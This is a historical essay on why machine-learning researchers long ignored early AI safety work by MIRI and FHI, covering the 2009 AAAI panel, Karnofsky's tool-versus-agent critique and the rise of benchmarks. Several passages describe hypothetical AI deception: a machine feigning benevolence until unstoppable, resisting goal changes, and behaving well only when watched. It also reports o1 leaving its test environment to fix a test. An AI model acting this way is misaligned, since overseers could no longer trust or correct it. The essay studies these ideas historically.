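# AI safety research and mainstream machine learning: why the builders of AI systems ignored early safety work, and how the two came together

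## Who the two communities were and what their terms mean

AI safety is research meant to prevent artificial-intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially by escaping human control. Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded a small American institute to ensure that machines more intelligent than people would be good for humanity. A group of philosophers at Oxford began working on the same problem a few years later. The people building AI systems worked mostly in machine learning, which means building software that improves at a task by fitting to data instead of following hand-written rules. For well over a decade, most of them paid little attention to the warnings. Today the leading AI companies have their own safety teams, and machine-learning conferences publish safety research.

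### How training works

Since 2012 the dominant form of machine learning has been deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and multiplies, adds and clips them in layer after layer. The result is another number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out random, so its answers are useless at first.

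To improve them the engineer needs data, here a large stock of photographs with the right answers attached, and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the network's answers are. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network puts 0.60 on "cat" for a picture of a cat, the loss is −ln(0.60), or about 0.51. Full confidence in the right answer would bring it to 0. The engineer's software averages the loss over a batch of pictures and works out, by calculus, how much that average would change if each weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

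new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number the engineer picks. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight drops by 0.02. After one step, the model might give the cat picture 0.61 instead of 0.60, for a loss of 0.49. The software repeats this with fresh batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. Large language models are trained the same way, except that the data is text and the right answer is the next word.

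Nobody at any stage writes down what a cat looks like, so builders can know a great deal about what a network does and very little about how it does it. They can easily measure its performance by running it on pictures not used in its training, counting the mistakes, and comparing the error rate with other laboratories' results. A fixed test for this purpose is called a benchmark. Builders can also print out every weight, but the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 had about 60 million weights, and a single weight means next to nothing on its own.

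Two networks with the same score may also achieve it in different ways. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, explains that this troubles safety researchers because a developer can reward exactly the right behaviour in training and still not know whether the system does the task as intended or only appears to, so that it can pursue something else later.

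Yudkowsky's institute had a different kind of machine in mind when it hoped for guarantees. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. They wrote that nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but that inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. That is plausible for a program whose search rule a person wrote, but a trained network contains no such handwritten rule to inspect.

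### The two groups around 2010

A typical machine-learning researcher of the time had a doctorate in computer science or statistics, worked at a university or in a company laboratory, and relied on research grants or a corporate salary. Researchers built their careers on papers at conferences such as NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Talk of matching the human mind was out of fashion. In *Ego, fear and money*, the New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) recall that few people were interested in AI in 2010, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain.

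Money then arrived fast. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published results from a network that recognised everyday objects. The three put themselves up for auction and, according to Metz and colleagues, stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still climbing, because they wanted to work for Google.

The safety side was tiny. Yudkowsky's organisation was then called the Singularity Institute and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and reported that it spent around $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees, with Yudkowsky the best paid at $80,000, and a handful of fellows who got room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Its income over the previous year had been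 $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

That dependence was not new. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, lists three donors who together gave $323,000 in 2007. It also records a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a quarter of a year's spending at the 2011 rate. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the institute was too small to do all the research it thought necessary and said it aimed to get others started.

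Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, had a more prestigious affiliation but not many more people. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, says it began with three salaried researchers besides the director. The main funder, Oxford's James Martin School, gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Much of the early work had nothing to do with AI. The institute's first big project, which had European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

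*Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a post based on correspondence with FHI's staff, reports that FHI had seven full-time researchers by late 2012, its largest team until then. Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that became FHI's most important funder, put FHI's revenue and expenses at about £1 million a year each. FHI's staff reached around 40 shortly before the pandemic, and the institute closed in April 2024.

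These figures suggest that the two organisations together paid around a dozen people at the start of the 2010s, not all of whom worked on AI. Google paid enough for Hinton and two students to cover MIRI's spending for 88 years. The comparison is loose, because a purchase price is not a research budget, but it gives an idea of how each side looked to a talented graduate student choosing a career.

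The two organisations also had a wider following of volunteers and readers. FHI helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. In 2009 MIRI launched LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and the future of AI that grew out of the blog. MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Few of the papers appeared where machine-learning researchers would come across them. In 2009 MIRI's fellows presented at the European and the Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy, at a forecasting conference, and at the institute's own summit. Karnofsky, who accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, told its staff that philosophy publications were "of questionable relevance" to whether they had the right team.

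### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally lasting catastrophe. Sandberg describes such a catastrophe as humanity losing its long-term potential, so a permanent dictatorship could count even if nobody died. MIRI and FHI cared about AI mainly because they thought it posed an existential risk. They worried that a very capable system might use the resources people live on for something else, not that machines would turn hateful.

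Capabilities research is the safety community's name for work that makes AI systems more powerful. Most of the field just calls it AI research. The separate name reflects a belief that progress can do harm if it comes before anyone knows how to control the result. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge generally useful for building advanced AI could work directly against their mission. He answered that a team with unique insight into AI ought to be able to publish or sell innovations in some harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff broadly disagreed, though they said they were still discussing the matter and might change their minds. Their position was consistent, but it ruled out much of the work that would have impressed machine-learning researchers.

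Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Burden and colleagues instead call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The two definitions differ because a translation program can do exactly what its user intends without having anything like the user's values. An agent that runs a company unsupervised would need something much closer to those values.

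Alignment is also different from competence. A system may fail because it can't do the task, or because it can but does something else, and BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment* notes that it is often hard to tell which. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, showed the difference. It had learned only to continue text. A user who typed a list of English fruit names with their French translations and stopped after "Apple" could expect the model to continue with "Pomme", but it did not reliably follow plain instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on existential safety for years, says this experience turned alignment "almost overnight" from something most AI researchers dismissed into a practical problem.

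According to the essay, "alignment" originally meant the problem of making an AI that people could safely trust with power. Once language models became products, AI researchers began to use the word for getting a model to do what they want. A company can largely achieve that without determining whether a much more capable successor would be safe.

Around 2015, people whose real concern was human extinction adopted "AI safety" as a broad label that also covered ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Later, many again used it as shorthand for catastrophic risk, though the broader sense remained in use. So a researcher who says "I work on safety" or "I work on alignment" may or may not share the early organisations' fear of extinction.

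### What it means to say that researchers ignored the warnings

The claim that machine-learning researchers ignored early safety work can mean that they never heard of it, that they heard of it and rejected it, or that they accepted it and carried on as before. Each would need a different remedy. Publicity, for example, helps when people haven't heard an argument, but not when they have heard it and think it's wrong.

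Never having heard of the work is the hardest form of ignoring to document, because it leaves no record. Karnofsky told MIRI in 2011 that the more famous of the people who ought to know better seemed mostly to ignore its arguments, while the people he knew personally and thought best placed to judge them disagreed. He could hardly have known whether the famous people had never read the arguments or had read them and not pursued them. Early safety work had a dozen staff and was presented at philosophy conferences, so lack of awareness must explain a good part of the neglect.

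Rejection did leave some evidence. In 2011 Shane Legg, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent deep learning researchers, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for it. They were rejecting a date rather than a claim about danger, but someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to ask whether it would be dangerous.

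Hinton's reply to a question from Bostrom shows that a leading researcher could believe his work was dangerous and keep doing it. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* reproduces the reply. Hinton had said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He was worried about misuse by governments, not a machine out of control, so the exchange is only indirect evidence about MIRI's warnings.

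The question is which of these three attitudes prevailed among whom, when, and what changed it. The people who build AI include two groups. Academic machine-learning researchers publish under their own names, review one another's papers and answer surveys, and most of the evidence is about them. Frontier engineers, the researchers and engineers who build the most capable systems at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are fewer and leave less of a public record. The two groups overlap (Hinton went from Toronto to Google), but a survey of conference authors may be a poor guide to opinion inside a company.

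A company's founders don't speak for its engineers either, and DeepMind is the clearest case. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do practically any mental task a person can. According to Metz and colleagues, all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, nine times what Thiel gave MIRI over roughly the same period. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011.

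Legg raised both AGI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they would react, because, he told TIME, "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers." Even in 2023, the company's internal group for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff. Many employees may have shared Legg's views without joining, so that figure is at best a rough sign of how far the founders' outlook had spread.

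DeepMind's founders had heard the warnings and believed them, and they responded by building the technology themselves. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this. He told Metz and colleagues that the aim was to reduce the downsides, not to stop or pause development. When Google and Facebook bid for the company, the founders demanded a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused the terms, and the founders sold DeepMind to Google for $650 million.

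It is less clear how much the safety terms influenced Hassabis's choice of Google. According to the *Book review*, he turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he was drawn to Google mainly by the promise of enough computing power. The oversight board held its first meeting in August 2015, more than a year after the sale.

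## 2000–2012: the first warnings and the answer of AI researchers

### The argument for Friendly AI

The warnings that DeepMind's founders took seriously, and most of their colleagues did not, went back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good predicted that a machine would one day be smart enough to make itself smarter and then find further improvements, a process he called an intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute concluded that somebody had to work out how to give such a machine good goals before anyone built one. Yudkowsky made an early attempt in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design document from 2001 that described what a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's.

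The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues gives the shortest version of the argument, which begins with how fast an AI could improve itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding more, but the easy improvements run out, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, but if each adds one and a half times as much, the tenth round alone adds about 384.

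Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no figure for this ratio and admitted the pace was hard to estimate, but expected it to be fast. They thought a lack of good software, not hardware, was holding AI back, so by the time someone found the right program, there might be enough spare computers to run many copies of it at high speed. They also doubted that human intelligence was near any limit, since people are merely the "first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization".

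Such a machine would not be kind by default, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of the energy and materials that people live on. It would also resist changes to its goal, whether the goal was good or bad. In the paper's example, Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to. The machine might even pretend to be benevolent until it was too powerful to stop, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little.

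Programmers could not just write down a good goal either. Human values are more complicated than people realize, and they change. An AI given the moral opinions of 1800 might now be trying to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might instead learn values by watching people and asking them questions, and aim for what people would want if they knew more and could think for longer.

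Yudkowsky and colleagues used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself. Stability was the hard part because they imagined a machine making a million successive changes to its own code without a single catastrophic error. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all of them with a probability of 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. Ordinary testing can hardly show that errors are much rarer than one in a million, which helps explain why the institute wanted mathematical guarantees. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested restricting dangerous technologies worldwide, but Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it.

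### Which steps depended on how AI would be built

Parts of this argument assumed that powerful AI would need a new insight and would not come simply from faster computers, as Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected. They also listed enormous datasets and better hardware among the reasons progress might surprise people. Since 2012, much of the progress has come from scaling, or training larger networks on more data with more computation. This weakens the case for a sudden jump, because scaling takes years and produces a series of weaker systems that researchers can study along the way, but it doesn't rule out a jump later on.

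The idea of a machine editing its own source code is also dated, because a neural network's abilities are in its weights, and there is no known way for a person or the network itself to improve those by editing them directly. Today's models do contribute to AI research, but mostly the way a human programmer would, by writing code and running experiments for the next model. That is still a feedback loop of the kind Good described, but nobody could establish its safety by proving that each edit leaves the goal intact.

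Other steps in the argument did not depend on the system's design. Human values are hard to specify for any kind of machine, and any system that pursues a goal could find a use for resources that people need. A system that understood its situation might also behave well only while someone was watching, whether people had written its code by hand or trained it. So an AI researcher in 2010 could have shared the institute's worry even while thinking its proposed solution was hopeless.

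### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did look into the worry. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. In the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said AI researchers would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, because more and more people were talking about intelligent machines. He compared the mood to religion, saying technologists' ideas were resonating in some ways like "the same idea of the Rapture".

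Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, who later explained why he thought opinion in the field had shifted. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included Andrew Ng and Tom Dietterich, both leading machine-learning researchers; Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon; and Sebastian Thrun, known for his work on self-driving cars. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI. The members talked by email and phone for several months before 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

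*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report on the panel's results. One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, and its members read earlier work on the intelligence explosion. The report records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup advised AI researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists were not worried, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems.

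Horvitz and Selman did not give reasons for this comfort. The closest their report comes to one is the slow pace of the field. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 because they had just learned to modify genetic material and urgently needed rules for it. AI had progressed gradually, and its scientists called the pace "somewhat disappointing". That was a fair description in 2009, and a good reason to expect powerful AI later rather than sooner, but it did not show that powerful AI would be safe when it came.

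It is also unclear how closely the panel examined the institute's version of the argument. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fear of losing control to lay people and to popular novels and films. They named the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed the singularity, and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but not Yudkowsky. They did not discuss the claim that an indifferent machine could be dangerous without rebelling. The members may have read the institute's argument, but the report contains no answer to it.

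The panel did support some research that would now count as AI safety. Its members agreed that methods for understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to avoid unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely each version was. The subgroup on shorter-term problems wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also recommended preparing for criminals and hostile governments that might build AI into malware. The panel was therefore more willing to support some of the work than to accept the institute's reason for doing it.

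Not all the members shared the scepticism. David McAllester, the machine-learning researcher who chaired the subgroup on control, described his views to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who reported them in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester was certain that machines would eventually out-think people, and thought it could happen within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. First, computers would become easy to talk to, which people would notice when automated help systems became useful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. Chatbots reached the first milestone well within a couple of decades. Fortnow thought the second would never come, because he believed people reason in ways that no computer can.

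The meeting made Mitchell more concerned about privacy rather than loss of control. He had arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He told the New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, in particular about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's private lives.

The panel is good evidence that some prominent researchers had heard of the intelligence explosion and rejected it. Others had probably not thought about the problem. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute, had talked to AI developers and found that they weren't necessarily aware of it. He says this in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an edited record of a call and the emails that followed.

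Tallinn also knew of an exception, Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of AGI. At a conference in Oxford, Looks had told other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is a single remark reported by a supporter, but it came from someone who was building AI at a large company. The field's leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also had three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, so by 2010 students could come across the idea there, though in little detail.

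### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The most detailed criticism of the institute came from Karnofsky, who was not an AI researcher but had spent more than a year talking to the institute's supporters and to sceptics he thought well informed. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he had called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. In May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. He thought its approach, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

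Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly intelligent machine and had an apparently airtight argument that its goal was Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He put the chance of disaster when somebody switched the machine on above 90%. The argument might contain a mistake, or it might be correct but rest on a bad definition of "safe", as often happens with security proofs in cryptography. Or the machine might have the right goal but a wrong picture of the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure. He was worried about relying on a complicated plan that nobody had been able to test and correct, which he called "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

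His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one for distance and traffic, and shows the best to the driver, who can follow it or ask for another. It doesn't try to get the driver anywhere. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent starts with the same calculation, but ends differently:

- both: find the action A that gives the highest value of P, according to the data D
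- tool: show A to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives
- agent: carry out A

Such a tool has no goals of its own, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. It could be as intelligent as an agent, and people could use it to study safety and to test possible goals before giving them to an agent. He thought people should picture advanced AI this way by default, because almost all existing software could run as a tool. IBM's Watson, for example, had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but could just as well display a list of answers with a score for each.

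Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He argued that better tools might change the world, or people's understanding of intelligence, so much that any theory worked out in 2012 would be useless. A year earlier, he had told Tallinn on a call that the institute's work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, then a young biophysicist and now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call and agreed. He found the institute's ideas so vague that he thought it most likely that "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens".

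The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky had read a very large share of its output and found no clear answer to his objections. He thought claims this important should have won more impressive endorsements. Even Thiel and Kurzweil, the famous supporters people cited to him, seemed to disagree with its specific views when he heard them speak. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to show it, and he feared the belief led them to blame other people's reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. They published little and spent much of their time on blogging and "rationality training". He advised donors who cared about the cause to save their money for a better organisation.

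### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in writing. In comments under Karnofsky's post, he added that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan, no list of the research problems it was working on and very few peer-reviewed papers. Many of the missing basics were in a beginner's guide to running a charity. He attributed the failings to "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

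One item on his list bears directly on why AI researchers paid no attention. The institute considered a new theory of rational choice, which it called timeless decision theory, its major public technical breakthrough. It had never written the theory up in a form that most researchers in the field could follow, and had only now hired a philosopher to do it. Researchers could hardly accept or reject work they couldn't read. (Outside experts reviewed some of the institute's later mathematics in 2016.)

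In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) also agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which it had not tried very hard to get. He defended its blogging and conferences as a way to find the money and people for a research team, which would need at least a few million dollars a year. He did not think the danger of a faulty theory was a reason to give up on theory. An attempt to build a Friendly AI might well fail, he wrote, but an AI that nobody had tried to make Friendly would almost certainly be worse.

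He also gave a version of the argument that did not depend on an intelligence explosion, the most disputed step. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify, but won't necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds that they will, and it should start early because it may take a long time. Under this version, the institute had less reason to concentrate on self-modifying code, and Muehlhauser now described its aim as training experts who could work on whatever kind of AI was developed.

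Yudkowsky himself answered Karnofsky's point about tools in June 2012, arguing that a very intelligent planner would be hard to make safe even if it only gave advice. It could not examine every possible plan, so its designers would have to understand how it selected which ones to consider. Explaining a plan would be just as hard. If the planner proposed a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people might have no way to check the claim. A planner built to make accurate forecasts might even select forecasts that come true because people believe them. Solving these problems would take the same expertise as Friendly AI, so he did not think Karnofsky's proposal avoided the need for the institute's work.

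He also denied that software normally waits for human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program buys and sells faster than anyone could approve the trades. He argued that people notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with, and that elsewhere human approval is often not worth requiring.

Tallinn had made a related point in 2011, which turned out to be the most practical of them. Anyone with a powerful tool could turn it into an agent by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the next action and then carried it out. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. But he had also written that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's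 car unless the owner connects the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

### Tools and agents today

Many reasonable people have since wanted to turn a tool into an agent. A language model by itself is close to Karnofsky's tool, since it takes in text and produces more text. A programmer can make it an agent by adding a loop much like Tallinn's, which gives the model a task, runs the command it outputs, feeds back the result and repeats. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it act on its own. The leading companies now sell agents that write and test software for hours with little supervision.

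In his reply, Muehlhauser had predicted strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents, and warned that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might still build an agent. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more capable as well as more profitable, because a system that acts can also learn from the results. Karnofsky had expected the main temptation to be a reckless grab for power, but the motive turned out to be commercial, because customers wanted systems that would do the work rather than describe how to do it.

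The tool–agent objection failed as a forecast of what people would build, but it holds up better as a claim about what they could build. People still use language models just to answer questions, and many agents can show each command and wait for approval. However, some of the safety Karnofsky hoped for is missing even when a person approves every step. He pictured a program that scored its options in steps people had written and could display. A trained network can explain its advice, but the explanation is more text from the same network and may not match how it reached the advice.

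Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training for harder tasks tends to make it more driven. Their example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. One incident can't establish a general tendency, and o1 was doing the job its testers had set. But it did so in a way they had not planned, and a system that only displayed its suggestions could not have acted that way.

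The institute did not foresee these agents either. It had expected a machine with an explicit goal to maximise, but the agents grew out of programs that predict text. Companies develop them by testing and correcting them, which is much closer to Karnofsky's advice than to a theory proved in advance. However, he had wanted the experiments to come before the agents, whereas the companies run many of their experiments on agents already in use.

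The distinction between tools and agents also turned out to explain little about why AI researchers ignored the warnings. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled that he had at first assumed the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern and weren't bothering to argue. He had thought the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for such a reason, but changed his mind as he got to know the AI and machine-learning communities better.

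## 2012–2017: what deep learning researchers counted as a contribution

The machine-learning researchers Karnofsky came to know judged most work by numerical results, and a new method earned attention if it scored higher than older ones on a standard test. This habit predated the argument over AI risk, and it put the Singularity Institute's work at a disadvantage before anyone had considered whether the institute's warnings were true.

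### How benchmarks became the standard

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the habit to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, using archives, publication counts and interviews with researchers, officials and executives. AI had a poor reputation in the mid-1980s because programs built from hand-written rules had not lived up to their promoters' claims. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed to fund speech recognition through a contest. DARPA would score each team's program on recordings the team had never seen, and the most accurate would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods.

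The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed rules that people had written. The program from the firm BBN, which used a statistical model fitted to recordings, won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", beat the rules by a wide margin. Years of debate before the contests had not settled which approach was better.

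Researchers soon ran such contests in other areas, often without the government. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 paper on what benchmark scores can justify, lists four parts of a modern benchmark: something to predict, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually became necessary, but not sufficient, for acceptance at the main conferences. Their claim fits most of the applied work but not every paper, since the same conferences kept publishing theorems.

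A score was also more reliable than a reviewer's opinion. In 2014 the NIPS organisers had two committees review the same tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted. If both had decided at random, the figure would have been 77.5%.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The contest that made deep learning dominant tested how well programs recognised objects in photographs. ImageNet, a research project that collected and labelled pictures from the web, supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and kept the labels of the test photographs secret. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label.

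The team from Toronto, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network that people now call AlexNet. ImageNet published these results for the leading teams:

| Team | Approach | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training photographs | deep neural networks | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with only the supplied photographs | deep neural networks | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | hand-designed image features | 26.2% |
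| Oxford | hand-designed image features | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | hand-designed image features | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | hand-designed image features | 29.6% |

Toronto finished almost 11 percentage points ahead of the next three teams, which were within one point of each other. The hand-designed features were formulas that experts had refined over many years to describe an image, for instance by the directions of its edges. AlexNet learned its own features from the raw brightness values.

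Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. A single network without that extra training still had an error rate of only 18.2%.

Many experts had ruled such a result out. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recalled that, around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that a good system needed careful design by someone who understood the task.

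Researchers changed their minds about deep learning quickly. According to the timeline in KubeDojo's *Chapter 43*, the vast majority of ImageNet competition entries in 2013 used deep networks of AlexNet's type, and almost all the teams did in 2014. By then the best error rate had fallen to 6.7%. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), said there had been "a lot of stigma around deep learning", and that it took striking results on a benchmark people understood to start changing minds.

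One number could do this because the sceptics already trusted the test. Their own methods had been scored on the same hidden labels, so they could not easily say that the Toronto group had picked a favourable example. The gap was also too big to be luck. Small gains on benchmarks often are luck. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of the field's reliance on scores, cites evidence that the winner can depend on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can be much larger than the reported gains.

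Sceptics could also check the result and build on it, because the Toronto team put its code online and training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The team also suggested using faster chips and more data next, since every experiment indicated that these would improve the results.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors showed that removing one of the network's middle layers made it about two points worse, but they did not explain why depth helped or offer a theory of why the network worked. Koch and Peterson describe the design as nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size, with about 60 million weights instead of 10,000.

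### What a theorem about ideal reasoners lacked

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had nothing comparable to show. A deep learning researcher could not run timeless decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice, on test data and compare its score with a rival's. There was no code to download, and no existing system that would work better once the theory was right. A reader might find the argument brilliant or pointless, but had no cheap way to find out which. (How machine-learning researchers judged MIRI's mathematics is a separate matter from whether they had any reason to read it.)

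MIRI did have an excuse, because nobody could collect a dataset of machines more intelligent than people, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at detecting the failures MIRI feared. A program that makes no mistakes on 100,000 test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 in 100,000, because a program with that error rate would pass the whole test about 5% of the time. That is 30 times the one-in-a-million rate that was too dangerous in Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine rewriting itself a million times.

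So the lack of a score was weak evidence that MIRI was wrong, but it gave busy researchers a much better reason to read something else.

### What highly cited papers valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) measured what the field's most influential papers presented as worthwhile. The study covered the 100 most-cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality treated as desirable.

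They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences in all. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time on whether a value was present, although agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers. The next most common values were generalization, meaning that a method also works on new data or tasks (89), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society the work might serve, and 98 did not mention any possible harm. Of the other two, one discussed harm and one only mentioned that it was possible.

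These figures show what researchers thought would persuade reviewers, which is not quite the same as what they believed. Conference papers are short, and someone who privately worried about AI might see no reason to give it a paragraph. Birhane and colleagues also looked for a much broader range of harms than human extinction. Still, 98 of the most-cited papers left out harm altogether, so the field clearly did not require researchers to discuss it in print, while MIRI was asking them to put it first.
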